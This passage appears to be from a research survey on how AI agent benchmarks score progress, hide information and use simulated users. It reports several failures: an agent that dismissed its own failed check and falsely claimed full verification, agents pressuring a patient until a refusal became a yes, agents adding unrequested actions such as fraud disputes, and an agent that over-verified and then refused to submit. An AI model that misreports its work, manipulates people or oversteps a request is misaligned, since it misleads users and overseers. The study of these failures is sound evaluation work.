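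A model can score high on the impossible tasks by doing very little. Mistral's small 2024 model averaged 76.8 on them and 29.8 overall, because it often failed to call functions when it should have. Lu and colleagues call the high score a side effect and don't credit the model for it.

ToolSandbox is still in use, but not always with its original scoring. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a scenario as a success if its score exceeds 0.55. In a scenario with four milestones, an agent can succeed by fully matching three, which is a much looser standard than requiring all four.

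### OSWorld-Pro

Desktop work is harder to follow than a list of function calls, because one step may be a click on an unlabeled button. *OSWorld-Pro*, which researchers at the chip company Nvidia released in September 2026, evaluates such work step by step. Its 305 tasks are divided into 2,814 subgoals, and human annotators supplied 67,264 labels. In 117 tasks the agent uses applications that are rare in other benchmarks, in 109 it coordinates at least four applications, and in 79 it works with an unfamiliar version of Linux or interface.

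A language model proposed the subgoals, and people corrected them. Annotators then labeled each step of recorded runs in four stages. They identified the subgoal the agent was working on, then judged whether that subgoal was possible in the environment, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Clicking "New Slide", for example, might complete the subgoal of adding a slide to a presentation. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, and the whole project took over 5,000 hours. A reviewer labeled each run independently before seeing the annotator's work. Their agreement was high, with Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.85 and 0.99 for the four labels.

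The scoring is sequential, so each step can target only the current subgoal or the next one. The published score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every subgoal that the annotators considered possible. Unlike the scores from AgentBoard and The Agent Company, it gives no credit for partial progress, although *OSWorld-Pro* also reports the share of subgoals completed.

Having people label every new run would be far too expensive, so the model GPT-5.6 Sol judges them instead. Compared with the human labels, it did well at some parts of this task and badly at others. The figures for the four labels are macro-F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses and give rare labels as much weight as common ones.

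| What the judge decides | GPT-5.6 Sol | Independent human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is possible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Share of subgoals with the right final verdict | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The judge marked too few cases as impossible, 5.1% compared with 15.3% for people. This affects the published score less than one might expect, because the human annotators decide which subgoals count.

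Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%, but its lead over Claude Opus 5, at 75.7%, was only six tasks, and each model had only one run. Opus 5 scored 7.7 points lower on *OSWorld-Pro* than on OSWorld, and the gap is far larger for some other models. Minimax M3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on *OSWorld-Pro*.

The step labels help explain such gaps. Only 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, and it often missed the button. Other failures came from persisting with impossible subgoals. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each one before moving on or stopping, while Claude Opus 5 spent 9.5. Opus 5 also had lapses, including a stretch of 59 steps unrelated to the goal.

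These progress figures are less reliable than the completion rates because they depend on the judge's weaker labels. The annotation rules also generally don't count verification as progress. An agent that reopens a file to check that it saved correctly will therefore look less efficient than one that assumes it did, even though the agent that checks would be better for many employers.

### From checkpoints to strict completion

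A high pass rate on checkpoints can go with a much lower rate of strict completion. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, about the average in *OSWorld 2.0*, and an agent passes each one 97% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all of them is

0.97^27 ≈ 0.44

So an agent that gets 97% of the details right finishes only 44% of tasks.

In practice the checkpoint results aren't independent. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with 27 checkpoints each and passes 97% of the checkpoints overall. If it passes everything in 94 tasks and half of the checkpoints in the other six, its strict completion rate is 94%. With the same partial score, the rate could be as high as 97%, if the agent misses every checkpoint in three tasks, or as low as 19%, if its 81 misses fall in 81 different tasks.

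Errors cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others. A few very hard tasks can contain most of the errors, leaving few or none in the rest. If an agent passes each of the n checkpoints in task i independently with probability p_i, its strict completion rate is the average of p_i^n over the tasks. This equals the average pass rate raised to the power n when all tasks have the same pass rate, and is higher when they differ.

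Another reason is that one failure can block everything after it. In the runs that people labeled for *OSWorld-Pro*, agents never reached most of the subgoals they missed. They completed 65.3% of the subgoals, never attempted 23.1%, and tried but failed at another 9.5% that were possible.

The published results show how strong the clustering is. The third column below is calculated as if every task had the average of 9.2 subgoals and results were independent.

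| Model | Subgoals completed | Tasks completed, if independent | Tasks actually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 24% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 52% | 74.8% |
| Minimax M3 | 52.5% | 0.3% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals than Claude Opus 5 but about the same number of tasks. If failed tasks are about as long as completed ones, Opus 5 missed roughly 59% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Sol missed roughly 27%. A person can finish the tasks Sol failed more quickly, but is also more likely to mistake them for finished.

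*OSWorld 2.0* shows the same effect on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. If each task had 27 independent checkpoints, that partial score would mean completing about one task in 11 million.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the right verdict on 94.1% of subgoals. If its errors were independent, about 43% of tasks would contain at least one wrong verdict. The true figure is probably lower because judging errors are likely to cluster too, but the judge's agreement on whether a whole task succeeded may still differ from 94.1%.

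None of this shows whether long tasks are hard because of their length. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should run the stages of a task separately, use those results to predict how often the agent will complete the whole task, and compare that prediction with the actual result. They call the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success the "horizon residual". If the predicted success rate is 44% and the actual rate is 30%, the residual is ln(0.44/0.30), or about 0.38. A positive value means that the agent does worse on the full task than its results on the separate stages predict, perhaps because its earlier actions made the later ones harder. The paper notes that the residual measures this gap but doesn't explain it. Checkpoint pass rates from full runs can't replace the results from separate stages, because they already include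 any effect of the agent's earlier actions.

### Objections to checkpoints

Checkpoints can penalize an agent for taking a valid route that the designers didn't expect. In one task from The Agent Company, the agent earns a point for opening the "Analytics" section of a project website. An agent that found the same figures elsewhere could lose that point and not be credited with full completion. Xu and colleagues reply that a correct final result receives full credit even if the checker misjudges an intermediate step. But an agent that takes an unusual route and then fails at the end could still lose points for valid steps.

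Other developers try to write checkpoints that any successful run would have to pass. Li and colleagues had people verify this for every checkpoint in WindowsWorld, so that menus, shortcuts and keyboard commands all count. *OSWorld 2.0* checks only the final state, in any order. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of AgentBoard's problems so that only one sequence of subgoals could lead to the goal. This makes the scoring fair by removing alternative routes, but real work usually has some.

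This objection applies most strongly to sequential scoring. One *OSWorld-Pro* task asks for a spreadsheet, a written report and a presentation. Its subgoals put the spreadsheet's chart before creating the report, although someone could start the report first. The developers say they included only tasks whose later subgoals depend on earlier ones. In this task, the dependence seems to be partly a matter of habit, and the scoring rules give the judge no clear way to credit an agent that works in a different order.

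Partial credit may also reward easy steps. Another task in The Agent Company is to download a database program, build it and launch it. Downloading the code earns 1 of the 6 points, so an agent that stops there scores 0.08. Xu and colleagues give harder steps more points, had someone other than the task's creator review the weights, and reserve half the score for full completion. *OSWorld 2.0* checks that each checkpoint reflects meaningful progress. *ProCredit* leaves out any check that already passes at the start, so an agent can't earn credit by doing nothing.

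These measures limit the problem, but the weights remain a matter of judgment. A pass threshold can help. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks at a command line, awards partial credit but counts a run as a pass only if it scores at least 0.95. The best of 17 models passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average was 6.4%. Its successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), argues for repeated checks during a run, because they show whether progress continues, stalls or disappears. A single partial score at the end can't distinguish an agent stuck for an hour from one still advancing when time ran out.

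Finally, a checkpoint might reveal part of the solution, as the alert about Dana's invitation did in the calendar example. This can happen only when the agent sees the checkpoints or their results, and in most benchmarks it sees neither.

The labor needed to build these benchmarks may matter more in practice than any of these objections. Lu and colleagues found that writing milestones took detailed knowledge of the functions and many rounds of revision, which they name as an obstacle to expanding ToolSandbox. Building The Agent Company, which has 175 tasks, took about 3,000 hours.

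### Which benchmarks tell the agent?

None of the main benchmarks with checkpoints shows the agent its results during the run, so none is rated "full" for this property.

| Benchmark | What the checker scores | What the checker tells the agent during the run | Checkpoint level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, WebArena, AppWorld, τ-bench | The result, as pass or fail | Nothing | Absent |
| AgentBoard | The highest progress reached so far | Nothing | Partial |
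| The Agent Company | Points for checkpoints, plus a large bonus for full completion | Nothing | Partial |
| ToolSandbox | The best match with a graph of milestones | Nothing | Partial |
| WindowsWorld | Essential checkpoints and the final state | Nothing | Partial |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Checkpoints in the final state, in any order | Nothing | Partial |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Subgoals in a fixed order | Nothing | Partial |

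A few newer benchmarks come closer to telling the agent about its progress. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of a web page, displays a banner once the page is in the correct state. It hides the target values from the agent, and argues that the banner can't serve as a shortcut because it appears only after the agent has succeeded. But with the banner, the agent doesn't have to judge for itself when it has finished. If a menu has only five options, the agent could also try each one until the banner appears. The banner reports success on the whole task, not on intermediate checkpoints.

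In *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark where the user revises the goal partway through, the next instruction arrives when the agent reaches a milestone. The agent can therefore infer that it has reached some milestone, but not that its work so far is right. For example, a search milestone counts as reached even if the search finds nothing. Each milestone must follow from the agent's current goal, not from the next instruction, so that the agent isn't penalized for failing to anticipate the user.

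*The Agent's First Day* (2026), a simulated workplace, produces written feedback for each checkpoint. The developers intend it for looking back on the work and learning from it, which is closer to a performance review than to a warning in the middle of a task. *ProCredit* also computes progress after every turn, but uses it only to train the model. (Giving an agent feedback and then letting it start the task again is a separate experiment.)

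### Would a deployed agent have such signals?

Deployed agents do get some feedback from the software they use. A form may reject a missing date, a program may fail its tests, and an email may bounce. ToolSandbox's connection error is the same kind of feedback. These signals mostly catch actions that the software can't carry out, so an agent that schedules a meeting at the wrong time gets no error from the calendar.

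Checking the content is harder. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a training method that recalculates an edited spreadsheet and compares it with a correct version. This works in training because someone has already made the correct version, but an employer who had one wouldn't need the agent. The survey adds that other work, such as slides, requires judgments about content and presentation, and that checking may become the bottleneck as agents get faster.

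Checkpoint feedback in a benchmark is more realistic for repeated work. A company that processes thousands of expense claims could write a check that every claim has a receipt and that the amounts match, and run it before the agent submits anything. For a one-off request, probably nobody has written checks in advance, so a benchmark that supplied them would make the agent look more dependable than it is.

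Without outside checks, the user may have only the agent's account of its progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) sets out a way to test such accounts with τ²-Bench, the customer service benchmark. The agent must end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage it has reached: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or finished. The software then replays the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and works out the correct tag from the resulting state. The database is unchanged in both of the first two stages, so the software can't distinguish them and accepts either tag.

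The agent must also construct its own checks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and harnesses work together, notes that no harness in its experiments showed the agent the criterion for success. The researchers inspected 45 failed command-line tasks by an agent built on the model Kimi K3. It had mostly kept track of its intermediate work but lacked a reliable way to verify that it had finished. In three of the failures, the agent's own check found a discrepancy. The agent blamed something other than its own work, such as a fault in its test, and reported that it had verified every requirement. Each time, the benchmark's checker failed the agent on the item it had dismissed.

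## What information is hidden from the agent, and does it change during the run?

In nearly every interactive benchmark, the agent sees only part of the environment and can check its work only against what it has seen. These benchmarks are partially observable in the formal sense, but far fewer make success depend on recovering what is hidden. Hidden information matters to a task only if changing it would change what the agent ought to do. In OSWorld, for example, a screenshot doesn't show the browser's cookie store, but an agent told to delete Amazon's cookies doesn't need to know what else is stored there. The instruction specifies which cookies to delete, so the agent only needs to find the right menu.

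### Where the missing information is

A fact the agent needs can be in one of four places. The examples come from the task of moving the meeting with Dana.

| Where the fact is | Example | How the agent can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the current screen | Another appointment is further down the calendar page | Scroll, or remember an earlier screen |
| In a record | The new landing time is in the airline's email | Search the mailbox |
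| In someone's head | Dana leaves at 17:00 on Thursdays | Ask |
| In an event that has not happened yet | The airline will offer a seat on an earlier plane | Check again later, or react to a notification |

A fact can move from one row to another when developers redesign a benchmark. For example, a shop's refund rules might be in the agent's prompt, where they aren't hidden, or in one of several hundred documents.

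Researchers disagree about how much of this to call hidden. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), which presents a healthcare benchmark also spelled CHI-Bench, counts only private information that the agent must draw out through interaction. It finds hidden state in τ-bench, some in AppWorld and The Agent Company, and none in OSWorld, WebArena or Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks). It describes the state in OSWorld and WebArena as fully visible through the screen or the page's code. The cookie store shows that this isn't literally true, but nobody in those tasks holds a fact the agent has to ask for. The definition also leaves out mid-run changes, because information about a change can't be withheld before the change happens.

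### τ-bench: what the customer wants

τ-bench divides the information the agent needs among three places. The agent's prompt contains a policy document with the company's rules. The database contains the records: 500 customers and 1,000 orders for the shop, and 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations for the airline. The simulated customer has private instructions with a goal and some preferences.

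Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a larger size, but would prefer a refund if the larger one costs more. The agent has to look up the order and the price, learn from the customer about the refund preference, and apply the rules on exchanges. After the conversation, the software checks whether the database is in the correct state and whether the agent told the customer any information the task requires. An agent that guesses the customer's preference correctly can pass without asking.

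### τ²-Bench: what is on the customer's phone

The customer in τ-bench can only talk to the agent. In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the customer can also use 30 functions to read and change the settings of a simulated phone, while the agent has 13 functions for the phone company's records. Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralized POMDP, in which two players act on the same state but each has its own actions and observations. For example, if the agent enables roaming in the company's records, the phone can connect abroad, but only the customer can see whether it has connected.

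Each task starts with one or more faults, such as airplane mode being on. At the end, the software checks conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service. The agent usually can't fix the problem alone. It has to work out which setting to ask about, explain how to check it, and interpret the answer.

To measure how much harder this makes the work, Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a customer. They gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of tasks with the customer and 18 percentage points more without. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 42% with the customer and 25 points more without.

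Hidden information explains only part of the gap. The agent without a customer could read the phone directly, but it also received the success criteria and didn't have to explain any steps. In a third version, the agent had to work through the customer but received the full list of correct actions for both of them. Scores rose again, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1, so part of the difficulty was working out the solution. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, success in the normal version was close to zero, and removing the customer helped less.

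Agents' performance also depended on the kind of customer. In some tasks the customer was a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with a phone, and in others a 64-year-old retired librarian who uses one for little besides calls, texts and photos. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the instructions gave the customer no personality, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

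These 2025 scores are well out of date. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company behind the τ benchmarks, reports that leading models now routinely pass 80% of the shop, airline and telecom tasks on a single try.

### τ³-Bench: rules the agent has to find

Sierra released τ³-Bench on March 18, 2026. Its main addition for text agents is a set of banking tasks, τ-Banking, in which the rules themselves are hidden. The agent has a collection of 698 documents on products and internal procedures, about 195,000 tokens in all, instead of one policy document in the prompt. On average, a task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 function calls. Some functions appear only in the documents, so the agent doesn't know it can perform those actions until it has read about them.

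One task combines a disputed transaction with a request for a higher credit limit. The agent has to find the policy for each and notice that the policies interact and that the order of the requests matters. If it handles them in the wrong order, the final database is wrong. Later, it has to reject a claim by the customer that contradicts the rules.

At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the tasks. Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench* (2026), reports that the rate rose only to about 40% when the agent received exactly the documents it needed, so finding them was only part of the difficulty.

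Scores have since doubled. At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. A different evaluator produced the launch scores, so the comparison is approximate.

Better agents search more selectively. Sierra found that GPT-5.5 averaged 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and its pass rate was 12 points higher. GPT-5.5 also searched again when the conversation took a new turn, such as a customer mentioning a medical emergency, while weaker models tended to search once at the start and rely on what they found. Another common failure, unrelated to missing information, was adding unrequested actions to the correct ones, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

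τ³-Bench also has a spoken version. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, it uses 278 of the existing tasks with the same functions, policies and checker. The customer states the facts, but noise, accents and a poor phone connection can keep the agent from hearing them. Text agents that don't reason before answering complete about 54% of the tasks, and text agents that do complete about 85%. Voice agents managed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Many failed at the start of the call, when they misheard a letter in a name or an email address and couldn't confirm who was calling.

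### When the simulated customer makes mistakes

A benchmark that gives some information only to a simulated customer depends on how well a model plays that customer. If the model reveals everything in its first message, the agent no longer has to ask. If its messages no longer reflect what the customer wanted, the agent may have no way to succeed.

Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations. The reviewers found that the simulated customer made errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the telecom ones. It made errors serious enough to prevent success in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. The telecom customer probably made fewer errors because it could read the phone's status from a function instead of having to stay consistent with a written description.

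*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. It used seven customer models on 375 tasks, with one run of each task per model.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.5's lowest score | GPT-5.5's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 114 | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% | 45.8% |

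Averaged over the four domains, GPT-5.5 scored between 64.4% and 79.6% depending on which of seven models simulated the customer, a range of 15.2 points. If the choice of customer made no difference, chance would produce a range of roughly 6 points among seven sets of runs this size. But about half of the range comes from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. With the other six, GPT-5.5 averaged between 72.0% and 79.6%, and chance could account for much of that. A poor choice of simulated customer can clearly distort a score, though choosing between two decent ones may matter less.

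The simulated customers had instructions to withhold each piece of information until the agent asked for it, but they often volunteered it. One opened a telecom call by giving a name and phone number. Jain and Sandhu recorded 480 failures of this kind, more than any other, but they changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. When a customer abandoned or departed from its goal, which happened 134 times, the success rate fell by about 51 points.

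When the customer volunteers information, the benchmark tests something different, even if the score doesn't change. In successful runs, agents made about one fewer function call and asked fewer questions when the customer revealed too much. The customer violated its instructions in some way in nearly a quarter of all successful runs. The telecom success rate therefore partly measures how well an agent acts on information it was supposed to extract itself.

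Jain and Sandhu used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the criteria for the customer's behavior and to apply them, and only one person audited a sample. The model also missed some errors. In 54 telecom runs, the customer failed to carry out a necessary action on the phone, but the model judged that 23 of those runs met every criterion.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a version of AppWorld in which the agent can consult a user, reports a far lower error rate. A manual review found that 4 of 312 user answers (1.3%) were incorrect. This rate is per answer, while the figures from Barres and colleagues are per conversation. If a conversation had ten answers and errors were independent, a 1.3% rate would mean at least one error in about 12% of conversations. *AppWorld-UL* also describes failures by the agent. Some agents detected that they were stuck but asked questions too vague for the user to help. Others received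 a correct answer and then violated an earlier requirement, or asked several questions at once and mixed up the replies.

A simulated customer can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people in the customer's role on 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and objected less when the conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) raises similar concerns and adds that simulated users can introduce demographic biases. Cooperative customers are probably the less important test for the customer service business, because an agent that does well with them may still struggle with someone who is annoyed, leaves out the order number and insists that they were already promised a refund.

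### CHI-Bench: information split between professionals

In CHI-Bench, the work itself divides information among the people involved. In US healthcare, a clinic often needs an insurer's permission before providing a treatment. The clinic has the patient's chart, and the insurer has its own records and reviewers. In care management, a separate kind of work, a nurse contacts high-risk patients to arrange support and has to learn from them what their charts don't record.

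Chen and colleagues built 75 tasks from this work, 25 each for clinic requests, insurer reviews and care management. The agent uses 87 functions across 20 simulated applications and can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents. It may play several roles in turn, such as the insurer's nurse and then its doctor. The agent can't edit a case after passing it on, so it may have no way to add a missing fact.

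The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, completed 28.0% of tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 29.3% of the clinic requests and 32.0% of the insurer reviews, but only 1.3% of the care management tasks. Giving it more or less of the handbook made little difference on the care management tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that it struggled to steer the conversation with the patient. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 32.0% of the same tasks, so this was more a weakness of GPT-5.5 than a general limit of agents.

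In another experiment, one GPT-5.5 agent worked for the clinic and another for the insurer, each with its own records. On 23 clinic requests, the success rate fell from 30.4% with a single agent to zero. This was partly because the standard was stricter, with both agents having to pass every check. But in 18 cases the insurer's side never completed the doctor's decision. Five cases needed a call between the clinic's doctor and the insurer's, but neither agent requested one. Two unnecessary calls took place in other cases.

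Chen and colleagues classified 5,886 failed runs across the benchmark and found that most failed for reasons other than not finding a fact. They attributed 35.4% to errors in clinical reasoning, where the agent often had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In another 23.3%, the agent never took a required final action. Invented facts accounted for 0.8%. In 5.7%, a patient declined to join a program, and the agent kept rephrasing the offer until the patient said yes. These failures are more troubling than their share suggests because the patient's final answer did not reflect what the patient wanted.

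Removing the handbook's section on procedures cut GPT-5.5's score on insurer reviews from 32.0% to 17.3%. But more reading material didn't always help. On clinic requests, the agent did slightly better with neither the procedures nor the medical library than with only one of them. With only one, it tended to keep verifying details and then refuse to submit the request.

### Seeing information without using it

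Results on both τ-Banking and CHI-Bench suggest that agents often fail even after seeing the necessary facts. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by placing the complete solution to each task inside the environment and recording whether the agent saw it and whether it acted on it. The paper calls the ability to recognize and investigate something unexpected but relevant "environmental curiosity".

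In Terminal-Bench and in SWE-Bench Verified, which is a set of real software bugs, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the researchers added a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task. They counted a solution as discovered if it appeared in the output of anything the agent ran, and as used if any of the agent's commands referred to it. Three models each attempted every task ten times: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks.

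| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Both columns are shares of all runs, not of runs in which the agent saw the solution. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 saw the solution in 78.6% of runs and used it in 49.9%, so it used about 63% of the solutions it saw. Engländer and colleagues' broader claim that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover therefore holds for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but not for every model on Terminal-Bench. With gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld, the command appeared in 97.5% of runs, and the agent called it in 0.5%.

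Engländer and colleagues used a model to classify the reasoning of agents that saw a solution but didn't use it. They found no case in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which it said it preferred its own approach. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 78.3% of these runs. The agents could use a solution when told to. Explicitly telling gpt-oss-120b to run the file raised its success on Terminal-Bench from 55.9% to 81.7%. Changing the file's name had little effect, even when the new name was an instruction to read the file first.

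Agents may still have had an unstated reluctance to use the solution file. In 44.6% of the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the file and left it alone, it mentioned the solution and moved on without explanation. Developers try to train models not to cheat, and many employers would prefer an agent that ignores an answer key. Using a corrected landing time from an airline's email isn't cheating, so agents might use that kind of information more readily. However, the standard Terminal-Bench prompt in this study told agents to investigate every file they found, so an agent that skipped solution.sh was also ignoring its instructions.

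Agents used the solution more often when they reasoned more. When gpt-oss-120b saw the solution on Terminal-Bench, it used it 17.7% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 45.7% at the high one. Inserting a reminder to reflect when the agent found the solution also increased use. Adding a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench reduced it, perhaps because the agent went straight to editing. The Cohere model's success rate on AppWorld was 44.2% after training on AppWorld tasks, compared with 34.5% after training on general command-line tasks, but it used the solution less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). An agent can improve on a benchmark by learning its routines while becoming less likely to notice when something is different.

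None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, and the gains from extra reasoning suggest that stronger ones would do better. The study is still good evidence that an agent can open the right document, which a checkpoint might reward, without taking in its contents.

### Events that happen while the agent works

In Gaia2, the phone-style benchmark by Froger and colleagues, events occur on their own schedule while the agent works or thinks. The checker compares the agent's actions that changed something in the simulated applications with the expected actions.

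GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall result in the original experiments, 42%, but it failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Careful reasoning is a disadvantage if the deadline passes before the model acts. The same delay would not affect the score in a benchmark where the environment waits for the agent. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 42% is a poor guide to current ability.

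*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, isolates one part of this problem, waiting. Its 100 tasks take place on ten imitation websites, including an email client, a music service and a stock trading site. A script makes emails arrive and prices move over ten minutes. The agent might have to report when a share price has risen by 10%, or like a new song if its lyrics mention "subway". To signal that it has finished, the agent opens a contact page, and the software then checks the database.

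In 38 tasks the agent only has to notice something on a page. In another 42 it has to keep acting to uncover the information, such as by opening chat channels to look for a particular message. In the remaining 20 the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still waiting when time runs out. Those 20 tasks prevent an agent from scoring well by always announcing success just before the end, but they also mean that an agent that does nothing scores 20%.

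Maldaner and colleagues tested three models with two ways of waiting. The sleep function pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The page comparison checks the page's text against an earlier copy once a second and calls the model only when something new appears. Overall success ranged from 46% for GPT-4o with the sleep function to 75% for GPT-5.4 with the page comparison. Without the 20 tasks where nothing happens, those rates work out to about 33% and 69%.

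With the sleep function, GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up too early. It would check a few times, report that it hadn't found the message, and stop. It passed only 70% of the tasks where nothing happens, compared with at least 95% for every other combination of model and waiting method. GPT-5.4's median cost per task was $1.17 with the sleep function and $0.23 with the page comparison. In 40-minute versions of the tasks, the costs were $4.65 and $0.48, and the agent completed 56 tasks with the sleep function and 69 with the page comparison.

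Events in SentinelBench leave lasting traces, so an agent that checks a minute late can still succeed. Maldaner and colleagues have not yet included tasks where the opportunity soon passes, such as buying a share during a brief dip in its price.

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, a set of 149 desktop tasks built on OSWorld that focuses on information that disappears. Most desktop agents receive one screenshot after each action, and in this benchmark important events happen between screenshots. In one task, a login page briefly shows a cache error message telling the user to click "Refresh". The message is gone by the next screenshot, so a typical agent keeps clicking "Login".

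The tasks cover four situations: a dialog or error interrupts the work, the task refers to something recent, such as the last setting used, the order of a list changes, or a cue in a text or video signals when to act. The best existing agent, based on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7%.

Liu and colleagues also built an agent that records the screen as video, picks out the relevant frames and has a second model review its progress. This raised the score of the same Qwen model from 15.1% to 22.1%. The frames alone raised it only to 17.4%, a gain of three or four tasks. Much of the remaining gain came from using GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer. When Qwen reviewed its own work, the score fell to 11.3%, below the original 15.1%.

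So missing a brief message was probably not the main reason these agents failed. The same Qwen model completed only 25.8% of ordinary OSWorld tasks, and the best agents now complete more than 85% of the Verified version. Until someone runs a strong agent on DynamicGUIBench, its low scores are weak evidence of how hard the hidden changes themselves are.

| Benchmark | Main hidden information | Hidden-information level |
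|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AppWorld | Facts on web pages or in databases | Partial |
| The Agent Company | Files, and some facts known to colleagues | Partial |
| τ-bench | The customer's wishes | Full |
| τ²-Bench (telecom) | The state of the customer's phone | Full |
| τ-Banking | The customer's wishes and the bank's rules | Full |
| CHI-Bench | Facts known to patients, clinics or insurers | Full, going by the description |
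| Gaia2 | Events during the run | Full, going by the description |
| SentinelBench | Events during the run, in 80 of 100 tasks | Full |
| DynamicGUIBench | Brief changes between screenshots | Full, going by the description |

### Were earlier benchmarks fully observable?

Liu and colleagues claim that DynamicGUIBench fills a gap because earlier benchmarks were fully observable. Their claim covers D-GARA and GUI-Robust, which deliberately disrupt the agent with anomalies such as unexpected advertisements and warning dialogs.

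A task is usually called fully observable if the observation contains the whole state, or at least everything about it that affects what happens next. A desktop screenshot almost never does, and an unexpected dialog hides even more of the state by covering whatever is behind it, so the claim is false by this definition.

The claim rests on a narrower definition, in which a task is fully observable if the screenshot taken after each action is enough to choose the next one. A warning that stays on the screen until the agent closes it fits this definition, but a message that appears and vanishes between two screenshots doesn't. The distinction is reasonable for the anomalies themselves, and persistent pop-ups don't test how an agent handles such brief messages.

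During a whole task, an agent may need information that is no longer on the screen. If it has to copy a figure from one document to another, the second document's screenshot doesn't contain the figure, so the agent has to remember it from an earlier screen. This is true whether or not an advertisement pops up along the way. Liu and colleagues count reliance on recent steps as hidden state in their own benchmark, so by the same standard it would count in other benchmarks too.

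This definition also makes observability depend on the harness as much as on the benchmark. On the same task in the same environment, an agent that receives a video of the screen can see the cache error, while an agent that receives one screenshot per action cannot.

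## Do the tasks change from one run to the next?

If a benchmark's tasks never change, an agent can reuse hidden information that an earlier run found, and it may not need to look at the screen at all. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded successful OSWorld runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and built a script of about one megabyte that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without checking the screen. The script completed 71.1% of the tasks, slightly more than the model's 70.6%. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, a phone benchmark that also resets to the same state every time, a script copied from Gemini 3 Pro completed 41.5%, compared with the model's 32.7%.

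A script that copies a model's actions can outscore the model because it needs only one successful run of each task to copy. If the model completes a task with probability p, the chance that k runs include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, known as pass@k. For a task that the model completes 30% of the time, eight runs give a 94% chance of a success to copy. If the same actions always have the same effect, the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k.

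The same researchers built DigiWorld, a phone benchmark whose tasks change between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45.7% of its tasks. The script completed 6.9%, all of them simple navigation such as opening the contacts list. A score on fixed tasks can't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 memorized OSWorld, though these results aren't evidence that it did.

### What can vary

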